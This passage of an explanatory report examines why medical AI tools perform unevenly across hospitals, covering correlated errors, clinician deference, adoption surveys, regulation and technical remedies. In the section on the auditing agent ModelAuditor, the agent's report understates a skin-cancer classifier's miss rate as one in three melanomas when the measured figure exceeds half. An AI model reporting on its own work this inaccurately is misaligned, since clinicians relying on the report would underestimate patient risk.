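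A shared fault can also be easier to find and correct. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) makes this point about employers who all use one hiring algorithm. The paper also argues that a shared algorithm need not leave more people without work, because the number of jobs stays the same whichever algorithm employers use. This second argument does not apply to diagnosis, because the number of correct diagnoses is not fixed and a shared fault can leave more patients without one. It applies better to scarce care, such as a fixed number of intensive care beds.

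Buying programs from different companies may not make their errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are large or come from the same company. *ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026) tested seven current systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, on 32 real cases, nearly all with scans or photographs. The systems gave acceptable answers in 21% of attempts. All seven failed the same 11 cases, but if their errors were independent, their overall failure rates would lead us to expect about six such cases. On one hip X-ray, all seven missed the same second fracture.

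These results are weak evidence about ordinary cases, because doctors picked each case for a feature they expected to mislead the systems. The comparison with independence is also uncertain, because whether models agree "too much" depends on what one assumes independent models would do, as Jo (2026) shows in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. For example, if some X-rays are harder to read than others, readers will tend to fail on the same ones even if they have nothing else in common.

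Human errors are not always independent, and two doctors can share more errors than two models do. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) compared two skin-cancer models and two dermatologists on 656 photographs. Both pairs were wrong together more often than expected by chance, and the dermatologists' results coincided more than the models' did.

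A hospital's main concern is whether the tool makes errors on the same cases as its own doctors. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians with five older language models on 2,133 written cases. When a model failed to list the correct diagnosis, an individual physician listed it 30% to 38% of the time, compared with about 51% across all cases. Physicians and models therefore tended to fail on the same cases, but a physician could still correct about a third of a model's misses.

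### Too little local evidence

The fifth premise is often true, but a hospital can make it true by requiring too much. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes that before adopting a language model, a hospital should compare its errors with those of its clinicians on the same cases. In the paper's example, clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of 1,000 cases and the model in 7.5%. If these errors were independent, both would be wrong in about seven cases, but both are wrong in 15. As a possible standard, the paper suggests rejecting a tool if the number of shared errors is more than 1.2 times the number expected under independence.

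With so few shared errors, chance has a large effect on the result. Amoei and colleagues calculate that a model whose errors were truly independent of the clinicians' would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and 60% of audits with 20,000. A small hospital that applied this standard would withhold nearly every such tool, however good it was.

A hospital without conclusive local evidence can start from the results at other hospitals and adjust its estimate as its own results come in, as in the example where it gave the two equal weight. A small local test that finds no serious problem may be enough to justify using a tool that has a 96% chance of being useful, but the same test leaves the question open if the chance is 58%. The argument for withholding a tool is strongest when results vary widely elsewhere, the average gain is small, and the hospital has little data of its own.

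### Who bears the risk

The company that sells a tool can expect good and bad results to average out over its customers, but a patient usually goes to one hospital and bears the whole effect of the tool's performance there. In the numerical example, someone who did not know which hospital they would go to would have good reason to want the tool used everywhere. Someone who lives near a hospital where the tool does harm would not have that reason, but they probably have no way of knowing that it does harm there.

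Contractualism is a moral theory that tests a rule by asking whether anyone affected could reasonably reject it. Hedden and Raghavan discuss the philosopher Kathleen Creel's contractualist argument that people whom a shared hiring algorithm shuts out everywhere could reasonably reject it if a feasible, low-cost alternative would shut out fewer people, and not just different ones. In medicine, this reasoning would give patients at a hospital where a tool works badly a strong complaint if a cheap test would have revealed the problem. Their complaint would be weaker if the only way to protect them was to deny the tool to the other 75% of hospitals.

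Unequal gains can be fair. Suppose hospital A misses 20 cancers per 1,000 patients and hospital B misses 10. One tool prevents five misses at A and causes one at B, bringing them to 15 and 11. Another causes one miss at A and prevents five at B, bringing them to 21 and 5. Both tools bring the average to 13, but the first narrows the gap between the hospitals and the second widens it. Someone who cares only about the average would see no difference between the tools, while anyone who gives priority to the worst-off patients would prefer the first, even though its benefits are just as uneven. To judge fairness, we therefore need to know how well each hospital did before it had the tool.

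Inequality is harder to justify when it affects the same group everywhere. In the skin-cancer comparison, both models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than expected by chance for the darkest skin, and 1.5 points less often for the lightest. The dermatologists' results showed no significant difference of this kind. A patient with dark skin would therefore gain less from going to a hospital that used the other model. The models are old and the image set is small, but average accuracy could not have revealed the problem.

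### Tools that only advise

Having a doctor make the final decision weakens the case for withholding a tool only if the doctor can recognise bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. The researchers showed them suggestions supposedly from an AI system and made 12 of them wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. Training may not prevent such errors. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which wrong advice from a language model reduced physicians' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points, even though they had received 20 hours of training in using AI.

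Some clinicians defer less readily. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* found that a group of mostly nurses accepted half of the incorrect recommendations they saw. It contrasts this with a study of 223 dermatologists, who relied mainly on their own judgement. People may defer less on tasks in their own specialty, although the radiologists' results show that expertise does not always prevent deference.

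Amoei and colleagues recommend that doctors record their own judgement before they see the model's, but answering first did not protect participants in the heart-sound experiment from wrong advice. When the system was always wrong, participants who answered first got 52% of their final answers right, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. The doctor's answer can also influence the model's. In another trial that Amoei and colleagues cite, the model's answer included all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of the cases examined when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should therefore not show the model the doctor's conclusions.

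### Where no doctor is available

The comparison changes if the alternative to the tool is no diagnosis. Suppose the average gain in a region without specialists is +6 instead of +2, because patients there would otherwise get so little care, and the standard deviation is still 3. Only about 2% of clinics would then do worse with the tool, and perfect testing would raise the average gain by just 0.03. Patients would lose far more by waiting for local evidence than they could gain from it.

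However, the larger gain is an assumption. Without a doctor, nobody is likely to correct the tool's errors, and the patient may have to supply all the information. In the British chatbot trial described earlier, people with a chatbot were no better at choosing the right level of care than people using a search engine or another source of their choice. The clinic's equipment and patients may also differ more from those of the hospitals that supplied the training data, which would make the spread larger. With an average gain of +6 and a standard deviation of 9, about 25% of clinics would be worse off, as in the original example.

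## Whether variable performance keeps tools out of clinics in practice

Hospitals have installed many tools without knowing how well they work on their own patients. Variable performance limits which tasks hospitals and regulators let machine learning do, but it hasn't stopped hospitals from buying the tools.

### Tools on the market and in hospitals

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised for sale. After its update of 4 September 2026, the list had 1,614 entries, 76% of them for radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). When the list had 1,247 entries, 96% of the devices had come through a procedure called 510(k), according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*. Under 510(k), the maker has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent"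 to one already on sale, but usually doesn't have to show that patients fare better.

The list is a poor guide to what hospitals use, because authorised devices may go unbought and some software needs no authorisation. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that US law exempts certain programs that advise health professionals, if the professional can independently review the basis for the advice.

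In the American Hospital Association's 2024 survey, 71% of US hospitals used predictive models linked to their health records, up from 66% a year earlier. Use was more common among customers of the leading record-software company (90%) than among other hospitals (50%), and among hospitals that belonged to a larger group (86%) than among independent ones (37%). A hospital's software supplier and resources therefore seem to affect adoption a great deal, although neither indicates much about how consistently a model performs.

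The first Epic sepsis model spread widely before anyone outside the company tested it. Epic developed it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and hundreds of US hospitals were using it by 2021, when the Michigan researchers published their disappointing results. According to Healthcare Innovation, one of the researchers, Karandeep Singh, became curious about such products after the university's health system asked him to chair a committee on machine learning. The health system already had a licence for the model, but no one had independently validated it. The researchers blamed its rapid spread on loose federal regulation and on how easily hospitals could switch it on in software they already owned.

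Epic replied that its system had helped clinicians save thousands of lives. It pointed to a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, which linked the model to a 4% reduction in deaths from sepsis. The reduction could have other causes, such as better sepsis care in general. But the two results can both be true, because a model that ranks patients poorly at one hospital may still prompt useful action at another.

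### What hospitals say about their tools

Sepsis alerts remained common after the Michigan study. *Adoption of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Poon, Lemak and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 43 non-profit US health systems in autumn 2024. The table shows the most widely deployed tool in each of three categories, and how many health systems reported a "high degree of success" with the category as a whole.

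| Category | Most widely deployed tool | Systems that had deployed it | High success with the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Reading scans | 90% | 19% |
| Risk prediction | Early detection of sepsis | 67% | 38% |
| Documentation | Drafting notes from conversations | 60% | 53% |

The most widely deployed tools were in the category with the least reported success. If hospitals adopted only tools shown to work locally, we would expect the opposite. However, the success figures are rough. Only five respondents reported high success with diagnosis, so the 95% confidence interval is about 8% to 38%. The survey respondents were also executives giving an overall impression, and their organisations were larger than most US health systems.

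When asked what held them back, 77% of the health systems ranked immature tools among their two biggest barriers, followed by money at 47% and uncertainty about regulation at 40%. Only 17% named reluctance among clinicians. The first figure does not establish that variable performance slows adoption, because the health systems weren't asked what they meant by "immature". They could have meant that a tool's performance varies, that it is inaccurate everywhere, or that it is awkward to use.

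Poon and colleagues suggest two explanations for the modest success of risk scores: the scores may be inaccurate, for which they cite recent studies of sepsis models, and busy clinicians who receive too many alerts may not act on them. The two problems can be connected, because a threshold that suits one hospital can produce too many alerts at another.

Many hospitals test their predictive models, though not always on their own patients. Healthcare Dive describes a study in *Health Affairs* in which 65% of US hospitals used such models, but only 61% of those hospitals tested them for accuracy on their own health system's data and 44% tested them for bias. Hospitals with high operating margins were more likely to run these tests. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) reports that 82% of the hospitals using predictive models in 2024 evaluated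 their accuracy and 79% monitored them after installation. These newer, higher figures include hospitals that checked only a few of their models, so they don't show that local testing rose by 21 percentage points.

### Separating variation from other causes

Payment is one reason an authorised tool may see little use. Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims*, searched billing records from 2018 to mid-2023 and found only two uses with more than 10,000 claims, one in heart disease and the other in diabetic eye disease. Hospitals don't bill separately for most AI tools, so the study misses much of their use. Still, if insurers pay nothing extra for a tool, a hospital has to recover its cost in some other way, even if the tool performs consistently.

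Workflow is another barrier to clinical use. Navarro-Ballester (2026), in *Bridging the validation gap in artificial intelligence in radiology*, points out that many programs run outside the software radiologists use to read scans. A radiologist may have to open another program and log in again. These extra steps would discourage use even if the program were equally accurate at every hospital.

Liability is harder to separate from variable performance. As Navarro-Ballester notes, the radiologist remains accountable for how the program's output is used. A doctor who is held responsible for a tool's mistakes has more reason to avoid it if nobody knows how often it makes them at the doctor's own hospital.

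Variation also adds to the cost. Because tools don't work equally well everywhere, hospitals can't rely on the maker's figures and have to collect cases, set thresholds and keep checking the results. When a hospital names cost as its main barrier, part of that cost may come from variation. The American Hospital Association's *How Do Health Executives View AI?* (2025) describes a survey in which executives gave the need for continuous monitoring as one reason for caution.

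Inconsistent output does not seem to deter hospitals much when staff can easily correct it, or when a tool is already part of their software. Programs that draft notes from a doctor's conversation with a patient are built on language models, whose output can differ from one run to the next. Yet every health system in Poon and colleagues' survey was at least developing or piloting one. The doctor was present at the conversation and can correct the draft before signing it. Sepsis models were also widespread, despite large differences in performance between hospitals.

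### Eye screening in Thailand

A tool can also work poorly in a new clinic for reasons that accuracy figures don't reflect. Google developed a classifier for diabetic retinopathy that matched specialists in laboratory tests, with sensitivity and specificity above 90%. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed its use at 11 clinics in Thailand for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. Nurses there had been photographing patients' eyes and sending the images to specialists, who could take weeks to reply. The classifier was meant to give a result within minutes.

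The system rejected poor-quality photographs to avoid giving unreliable results. In the first six months it rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21%. Most of the clinics had no room they could properly darken, which made it harder to take a clear photograph. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist elsewhere, even when the nurse thought the image looked healthy. Slow internet connections also delayed results, because the clinics had to upload each photograph.

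None of this shows that the classifier misdiagnosed more patients than expected. Rejecting a blurred image is a sensible precaution against possible errors from distribution shift, but the patient then has to travel and the nurse has more work. The size of that burden depends on a clinic's lighting, staff and equipment, so a laboratory test that includes only good photographs cannot measure it.

The system's later results were better than its reputation as a failed experiment suggests. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) reports on 7,651 patients from nine Thai primary-care sites. For sight-threatening disease, the system had a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%, compared with 84.8% and 95.5% for the specialists who checked its work. These figures don't count the time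 lost to unusable photographs, but they show that the classifier was accurate in ordinary clinics. In 2024 Google licensed the technology to companies in Thailand and India, which aimed to provide six million screenings over ten years. The early difficulties therefore led to changes and delayed wider use, but did not prevent it.

### Breast screening in Sweden and Germany

The evidence for AI in mammography is stronger than for almost any other use of medical AI. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each examination, or to screening supported by Transpara, a program that scores each examination's risk from 1 to 10. In the Transpara group, one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

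The German PRAIM study followed 463,094 women at 12 screening sites that used a program from the company Vara. Radiologists decided for each examination whether to use the program, so the study was not randomised, but the researchers adjusted for differences between the two groups. The program marked some examinations as normal and warned radiologists if they were about to dismiss one it had rated highly suspicious.

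| | MASAI | PRAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | 4 | 12 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, with AI | 6.4 | 6.7 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, without AI | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000, with AI | 21 | 37 |
| Women recalled per 1,000, without AI | 19 | 38 |

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), who reported the MASAI figures in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial*, also found that radiologists had 44% fewer examinations to read with AI. A higher detection rate could partly reflect slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm, so it is important to also count the cancers that screening misses. Gommers and colleagues (2026) counted those that appeared between screening rounds and found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but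 the result met the trial's target of showing that AI support was not worse.

Both studies test the program and the radiologists together, with at least one radiologist reading every examination. The results are therefore more useful to a screening service than the program's accuracy alone, but they don't support letting the program decide by itself. By contrast, the Scottish service whose recall rate jumped after a software upgrade was testing what a different program would do at a fixed threshold, with nobody to overrule it.

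The main results of both studies combine all the sites, so a new screening service cannot use them to estimate how much its own results might differ. MASAI would be a weak test of variation between sites anyway, because its four sites belonged to one region and used one type of X-ray machine. PRAIM is more informative because it had 12 sites across Germany. But *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports PRAIM's main result as an average increase in detection of 17.6%, and a few sites could have gained nothing.

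A list of the 12 results could show differences that are due only to chance. If each site had about 39,000 women and AI support found exactly one more cancer per 1,000 women at every site, the gain measured at each site would have a standard error of about 0.8 per 1,000. Roughly one site in ten would then appear to find fewer cancers with AI. A prediction interval would account for this chance variation.

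In Germany, the 12 sites began using the program routinely before the evidence was available, and PRAIM then measured the results. The large studies therefore justified and encouraged a practice that some services had already begun.

### What regulators ask about other sites

Most authorised devices have much less evidence. In *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (2021), Eric Wu, Kevin Wu and colleagues examined the public summaries of 130 devices that the FDA authorised between 2015 and 2020. The summaries reported no test at more than one site for 93 devices, tests at two sites for eight, and tests at three or more for 29 (22%). Makers may have given the FDA results that the summaries omit, but hospitals cannot use those results unless they see them.

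A more recent review suggests that reporting is still patchy. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) covered 903 devices. The public documents reported a clinical performance study for 56% of the devices and stated that there had been none for 24%. Fewer than a third of the studies gave separate results for men and women.

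The FDA has proposed asking for more in its draft guidance of January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which recommends that makers test devices on data from sites that supplied no training data. It also recommends reporting results separately for subgroups, which according to Mondaq should generally include the clinical site and the equipment that acquired the data. According to MedTech Dive, makers should also have a plan for monitoring performance after release. If makers published this information, buyers would have much of what they need to judge how much performance varies between hospitals. But the recommendations are not binding, and the FDA has put the final version on the "B-list" of its guidance agenda, below its main priorities.

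The FDA also lets makers plan for updates. A maker normally needs a new submission for a significant change to a device. Under a "predetermined change control plan", it describes the changes and how it will test them in advance, and can then make them without another submission. The FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI devices in August 2025. The Federal Register's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026) sets out a class of radiology software that comes with one. The plans are still uncommon. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* found references to them in 12 of that quarter's 86 authorisations.

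Change plans can make it easier to correct a model that performs badly on a new scanner. They also mean a hospital may receive a retrained model that no regulator has reviewed in its final form, so the hospital has more reason to repeat its own tests after an update.

In April 2026, the FDA denied a petition from the company Harrison.ai to exempt several types of radiology software from 510(k) review if the maker already had a clearance and met certain conditions, such as monitoring. The exemption would have meant relying on makers and users to catch performance problems. *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, in Becker's Hospital Review, lists "device performance variability" among the agency's reasons.

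Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the petition had argued radiologists would readily notice changes that affected safety. The FDA replied that a doctor often doesn't know the true diagnosis when the program gives its answer. With a suspicious mammogram, for example, only a biopsy may show whether the program was right. The FDA also examined all the devices it had cleared under one product code over several years. It had put the application for every one of them on hold at some point, for reasons that included weak performance tests or results, even though many of the makers had won authorisation before. All of these devices eventually reached the market, so poor evidence delayed them but did not keep them out.

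Oversight is weaker after a device goes on sale. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the FDA acknowledged that the retrospective tests used for many devices "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". It asked how hospitals and makers detect falling performance and what should trigger a closer look, but stressed that it was not proposing new policy. Congress has since told the agency to report on whether it needs new legal powers to oversee devices after deployment.

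The European Union's AI Act addresses local conditions more directly. Training and testing data for high-risk systems must take account of the geographical and functional setting where the system will be used, as far as its purpose requires. Makers must also state the system's accuracy in the instructions and monitor it after sale. An amendment has postponed these duties to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Until then, makers must follow the EU's existing rules for medical devices, which already require clinical evidence and surveillance after sale.

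### Which uses remain restricted

Regulators and hospitals are most cautious about tools that would act without a doctor, and typical new products still leave the diagnosis to a radiologist. *FDA Clears Emerging AI Triage Software for Nine Findings on Abdominopelvic CT* (Hall, 2026) describes one that the FDA cleared in November 2026. It helps with triage by checking abdominal CT scans for nine findings, such as a perforated bowel. If the software misses one, the radiologist can still find it, though perhaps later.

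Autonomous diagnosis is possible when the task is narrow and the maker has tested the tool in the places where it will be used. In 2018 the FDA authorised a program, now called LumineticsCore, that detects diabetic retinopathy without a specialist reading the photographs. Its maker had tested it on 900 patients at ten primary-care sites, with 87% sensitivity and 91% specificity. A positive result sends the patient to an eye doctor, so a false alarm leads to an unnecessary visit rather than directly to treatment.

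Language models face a higher barrier as medical devices. By September 2026 the FDA had authorised no devices that use generative AI, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. In November it gave a "breakthrough" designation to Harrison.ai's software for drafting radiology reports, as the company announced in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). The designation helps a maker through the review but does not permit it to sell the product. The agency is still working out how to test such systems. In a discussion paper published in August 2026, it considered assessing their competence somewhat as medical schools and hospitals assess doctors, first with benchmarks and then in clinical use. Inconsistent answers alone cannot explain the absence of authorised products, because false statements and the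 wide range of questions are also difficulties.

Hospitals also use predictive models more often to warn staff than to tell them what to do. In 2024, about 92% of hospitals that used these models used them to predict risks for inpatients, and about 45% used them to recommend treatments. The American Hospital Association thinks the lower figure probably reflects a lack of confidence in the tools' accuracy and reliability. That is plausible, but the survey behind these figures did not cover hospitals' reasons.

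The barrier is much weaker for hospitals that only lack their own data. Small hospitals are less likely than large ones to use predictive models (59% compared with 96% in 2024), and they have fewer patients to test them on. But they also have less money and fewer specialists, and the surveys don't separate these causes. No general US rule requires a hospital to test a model on its own patients before using it, and many of the hospitals in the *Health Affairs* study had not done so.

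## Ways to reduce the variation or manage it locally

Developers can reduce some of this variation during training, and hospitals can measure and manage much of the rest, but each remedy addresses only some of the causes.

| Remedy | What it can reduce or reveal | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging several trained models | Differences between training runs | Errors that most runs share |
| Training on varied hospitals, stains and scanners | Dependence on one hospital's equipment | Differences in patients and diagnostic habits |
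| Stress tests | Failures that someone thought to test for | Failures that nobody expected |
| Silent running | Inaccuracy at the hospital itself | How staff respond to the tool |
| A local threshold | Too many or too few alerts | Poor ranking of patients |
| Referring uncertain cases to a doctor | Errors made with low confidence | Confident errors |
| Monitoring | Changes after installation | Small changes at small hospitals |

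### Averaging several models

A developer can train the same model several times with different random seeds and average the predictions. If a patient's predicted risk has a standard deviation of *σ* across seeds, the average of *m* runs has a standard deviation of *σ*/√*m*. In Miller and Blume's simulation, predictions for a typical patient near the threshold ranged over about 9 percentage points when only the seed changed, even with 5,000 training patients. Averaging 25 networks would reduce this range to about 2 points, but it would not reduce an error that all 25 share.

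Averaging can also reduce the instability that comes from the choice of training patients. In *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Matijevic and Yau (2026) averaged the predictions of 200 networks, each trained on a random resample of the same patients. The average is hard to explain to a doctor because the networks use the predictors in different ways, so they also trained a single network with a penalty for departing from the predictions of the 200. On the GUSTO-I heart attack data, this network's predictions differed from the median of the 200 by 1.9 percentage points on average, compared with 5.9 for an ordinary network. The AUCs were similar.

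The improvement is probably smaller than it looks, because the penalised network was trained to match the same 200 networks it was then compared with. A stricter test would repeat the whole procedure on new patients and compare the two resulting models. The ordinary network also seems to have been unusual. For 87% of patients, its prediction was further from the median than 95% of the resampled networks' predictions, when we would expect this for about 5% of patients.

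Averaging may not help at a new hospital, even when the versions differ only in their seed. In the toy tumour classifier described earlier, half of the versions follow texture and half follow stain colour. The average of many versions gives the two features nearly equal weight, but the one with slightly more weight decides every case in which they disagree. The averaged model is therefore right either 95% or 50% of the time at the new hospital, just like a single version. A majority vote of 25 versions would follow texture about 85% of the time if 60% of the versions followed it, and about 15% of the time if 40% did.

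For a similar reason, D'Amour and colleagues caution that averaging models that perform about equally well is not guaranteed to beat carefully choosing one. Averaging their 50 classifiers of everyday photographs substantially raised accuracy on ordinary test images, but on heavily pixelated images the average of all 50 never beat the best single classifier. This comparison favours the single classifier because the team picked it by its results on those same pixelated images. A developer can choose this way only with data that resemble the new setting.

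### Training on more varied data

Training on data from many hospitals can keep a model from treating a particular stain or scanner as a sign of disease. This works only if each hospital supplies patients both with and without the disease, and the proportions are similar across hospitals. In the chest X-ray study, combining data from two hospitals with very different rates of pneumonia let the model use signs of which hospital an image came from to predict the disease.

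A developer with data from only one hospital can imitate some of the variety between hospitals by randomly changing the colours of the training images. Tomar, Binder and Kleppe (2024), in *Are nuclear masks all you need for improved out-of-domain generalisation?*, devised a method that uses black-and-white outlines of the cell nuclei. During training, it penalises the network for representing a slide and its outlines differently, which pushes the network to rely on the shape and arrangement of the nuclei rather than on colour. They trained models on lymph-node slides from one of five Dutch hospitals and tested them on slides from the other four, repeating this for each hospital with ten models per method.

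| Training method | Average accuracy at the other hospitals | Range, depending on the training hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62% | 54% to 73% |
| With random colour changes and blurring | 86% | 75% to 93% |
| With those changes and outlines of nuclei | 92% | 90% to 93% |

The outlines raised the average and nearly eliminated the effect of which hospital supplied the training slides. But every method lost 12 to 14 points when the team tested the models on breast tissue instead of lymph nodes. Differences in how pathologists labelled the two datasets may explain some of this loss. Another likely cause is that epithelial cells in a lymph node are almost certainly cancer, because lymph nodes do not normally contain them, whereas healthy breast tissue contains many.

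Researchers have proposed many more complicated methods, known as domain generalisation, for training models that work at hospitals that did not supply their training data. *Benchmarking Domain Generalization Algorithms in Computational Pathology* (Zamanitajeddin, Jahanifar and colleagues, 2024) compared 30 methods on three tasks in 7,560 training runs, scoring each by F1, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. Most methods averaged between 81% and 85%, and ordinary training, at 82.6%, was about as good as most of the others. The two best were pretraining on tissue images (87.7%) and randomly altering the stain (86.5%). The pretraining score is inflated because the pretraining images came from the same public collection as one of the test sets.

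These averages also combine different problems. In two of the tasks, the models had to generalise to other types of tumour, some of them in dogs. Only the third task, which used the Dutch lymph-node slides, tested generalisation to other hospitals. Ordinary training came third of the 30 methods on that task, with an F1 of 95.4% against 96.1% for the best. That F1 is far better than the 70% accuracy at the fifth hospital in the WILDS study. The newer benchmark used a pretrained network, trained it on four hospitals instead of three, and averaged results over all five hospitals, so it is not clear which change mattered most. A developer would probably gain more from another hospital's data and simple colour changes than from a complicated training method.

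Scanning the same tissue on several machines shows a model more directly which differences to ignore. In *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology*, Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026) left eight foundation models unchanged and trained smaller networks on their embeddings. They added two penalties to the training, one if the network represented the same piece of tissue differently across scanners and one if its final scores for the two scans differed.

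The test of survival prediction in bowel cancer used two slides from each of 2,875 patients. A British laboratory had stained and scanned one, and a Norwegian laboratory had stained the other and scanned it on five machines. With ordinary training, predictions for two scans from the same patient agreed in about 80% to 93% of comparisons, depending on the foundation model. Training with the penalties raised agreement above 95% for six of the eight models, and accuracy was similar or better. The largest gain in accuracy came on a second task, predicting whether cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. With the foundation model Virchow2, agreement rose from 83% to 97% and the AUC from 0.64 to 0.73.

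Consistent predictions can still be wrong, as the AUC of 0.73 shows. If the penalties are too heavy, predictions from different scans agree even more but accuracy falls. The best weight ranged from 7.5 to 150 across models and tasks, so the developer needs a separate set of patients to choose the weight. The penalties also do not correct for differences between hospitals in patients' age, severity of illness or diagnostic criteria.

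### Correcting slides and embeddings

Some corrections do not change the foundation model. Stain normalisation recolours every slide to match a reference slide. Batch correction adjusts the embeddings from each centre so that their overall statistics match. Kömen and colleagues found that such corrections reduced errors caused by hospital signatures but did not eliminate them. According to Ebbert and Della Corte's summary of that work, even using both methods together did not remove the drop in performance between centres.

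A hospital's signature in its images involves more than colour. *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* found that the signatures survived stain normalisation and appeared in many different components of the embeddings. Stain normalisation can also reduce the benefit of other methods. In Tomar and colleagues' experiment, it raised accuracy from 62% to 73% with ordinary training, but lowered it from 86% to 82% when training included random colour changes. Batch correction, which forces embeddings from different centres to match, can remove signs of cancer too if one centre treats mostly cancer patients and another mostly healthy people.

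Training the foundation model itself further looks more promising. Filiot and colleagues, who work for the company Waiv, raised Phikon-v2's robustness index on the Dutch lymph-node slides from 0.02 to 0.70, although none of the hospitals that produced those slides had supplied images for the extra training. The same method raised the index of an older model, Phikon, only from 0.01 to 0.24. Building larger models may not be enough, since Yajnik and colleagues found that some medium-sized pathology models were at least as robust as larger ones.

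Removing differences between hospitals would still leave differences between patients. The nine prostate biopsies in Ebbert and Della Corte's study all came from one institution, but classifiers built on each of the seven foundation models were 20 to 27 percentage points less accurate on a new biopsy than on new patches from biopsies used in training.

### Stress tests and automated audits

A developer can look for such failures before a hospital installs the tool. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test. The first compares performance between patient groups. The second uses data that differ from the training data in a known way, such as photographs from a new camera. The third changes one feature of a case to see how the prediction responds.

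It helps to compare individual decisions as well as overall scores. In the kidney experiment, the team altered early-morning records to look as if they came from later in the morning, and removed some of the blood tests. Two versions of the model that differed only in their random seed then withdrew 1,378 and 1,425 warnings. Only 459 of these warnings were the same, so the two versions had failed for mostly different patients.

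Models often do well on one stress test and badly on another, so developers have to design tests for the intended use, which takes expertise. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) presents ModelAuditor, a system meant to supply that expertise with a language model. The user describes where an image classifier will be used, and two language-model agents debate which performance measures to use and which changes to simulate, such as dimmer lighting or a different stain. The system then tests the classifier on hundreds of altered versions of the data and writes a report with advice on retraining. An audit takes under ten minutes and costs less than $0.50.

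ModelAuditor identified lighting, framing and overconfidence as weaknesses in a skin-cancer classifier that a user planned to run on smartphone photographs. The classifier's AUC did fall by more than 15% on less carefully taken photographs from elsewhere. Across three medical tasks, following the system's advice recovered 15% to 25% of the lost performance. This gain is useful but modest. For example, an AUC that had fallen from 0.90 to 0.80 would return to about 0.82.

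Someone also has to check ModelAuditor's report. According to the report, the skin-cancer classifier would miss one in three melanomas under typical clinic lighting. But the classifier's measured sensitivity was only 0.59 to begin with and fell to 0.47 after a modest change in brightness, which means it missed more than half. Simulated lighting changes also don't test how the classifier performs when patients or diagnostic habits differ.

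Most developers in pathology lack the data and computing power to retrain a foundation model, but they can still test whether the tools they build on one tolerate variation in staining. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* describes such a test.

### Running the tool silently

In a silent trial, the hospital runs the tool on current patients without showing staff the predictions, then compares each prediction with the outcome. A test on old records is quicker, but those records may contain diagnoses and laboratory results that staff entered after the tool would have made its prediction. A silent trial uses only the data available at the time, and it also exposes technical faults, such as a missing data feed. Because staff do not see the predictions, the trial cannot change patients' treatment or show whether staff would respond usefully to an alert.

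*All models are local* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) recommends using data from the silent period to adjust the model. It cites a study that adapted a general model of patient deterioration to covid-19 with small amounts of data from the first weeks of the pandemic. But adjusting the weights produces a new version of the model, and the hospital cannot fairly test it on the patients it used for the adjustment. If a silent trial yields 100 patients with the disease and the hospital uses 50 for each purpose, both the adjustment and the test become less reliable.

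### Setting a local threshold

A hospital can often correct the number of alerts without changing the model, as the Scottish breast-screening study showed. Suppose it wants a sensitivity of 80% and has scores for 100 local patients with the disease. It sorts them by score, sets the threshold so that 80 are at or above it, and then uses other patients to check how many false alerts this would cause.

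If the tool reports probabilities, the hospital can correct those instead:

*new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds*

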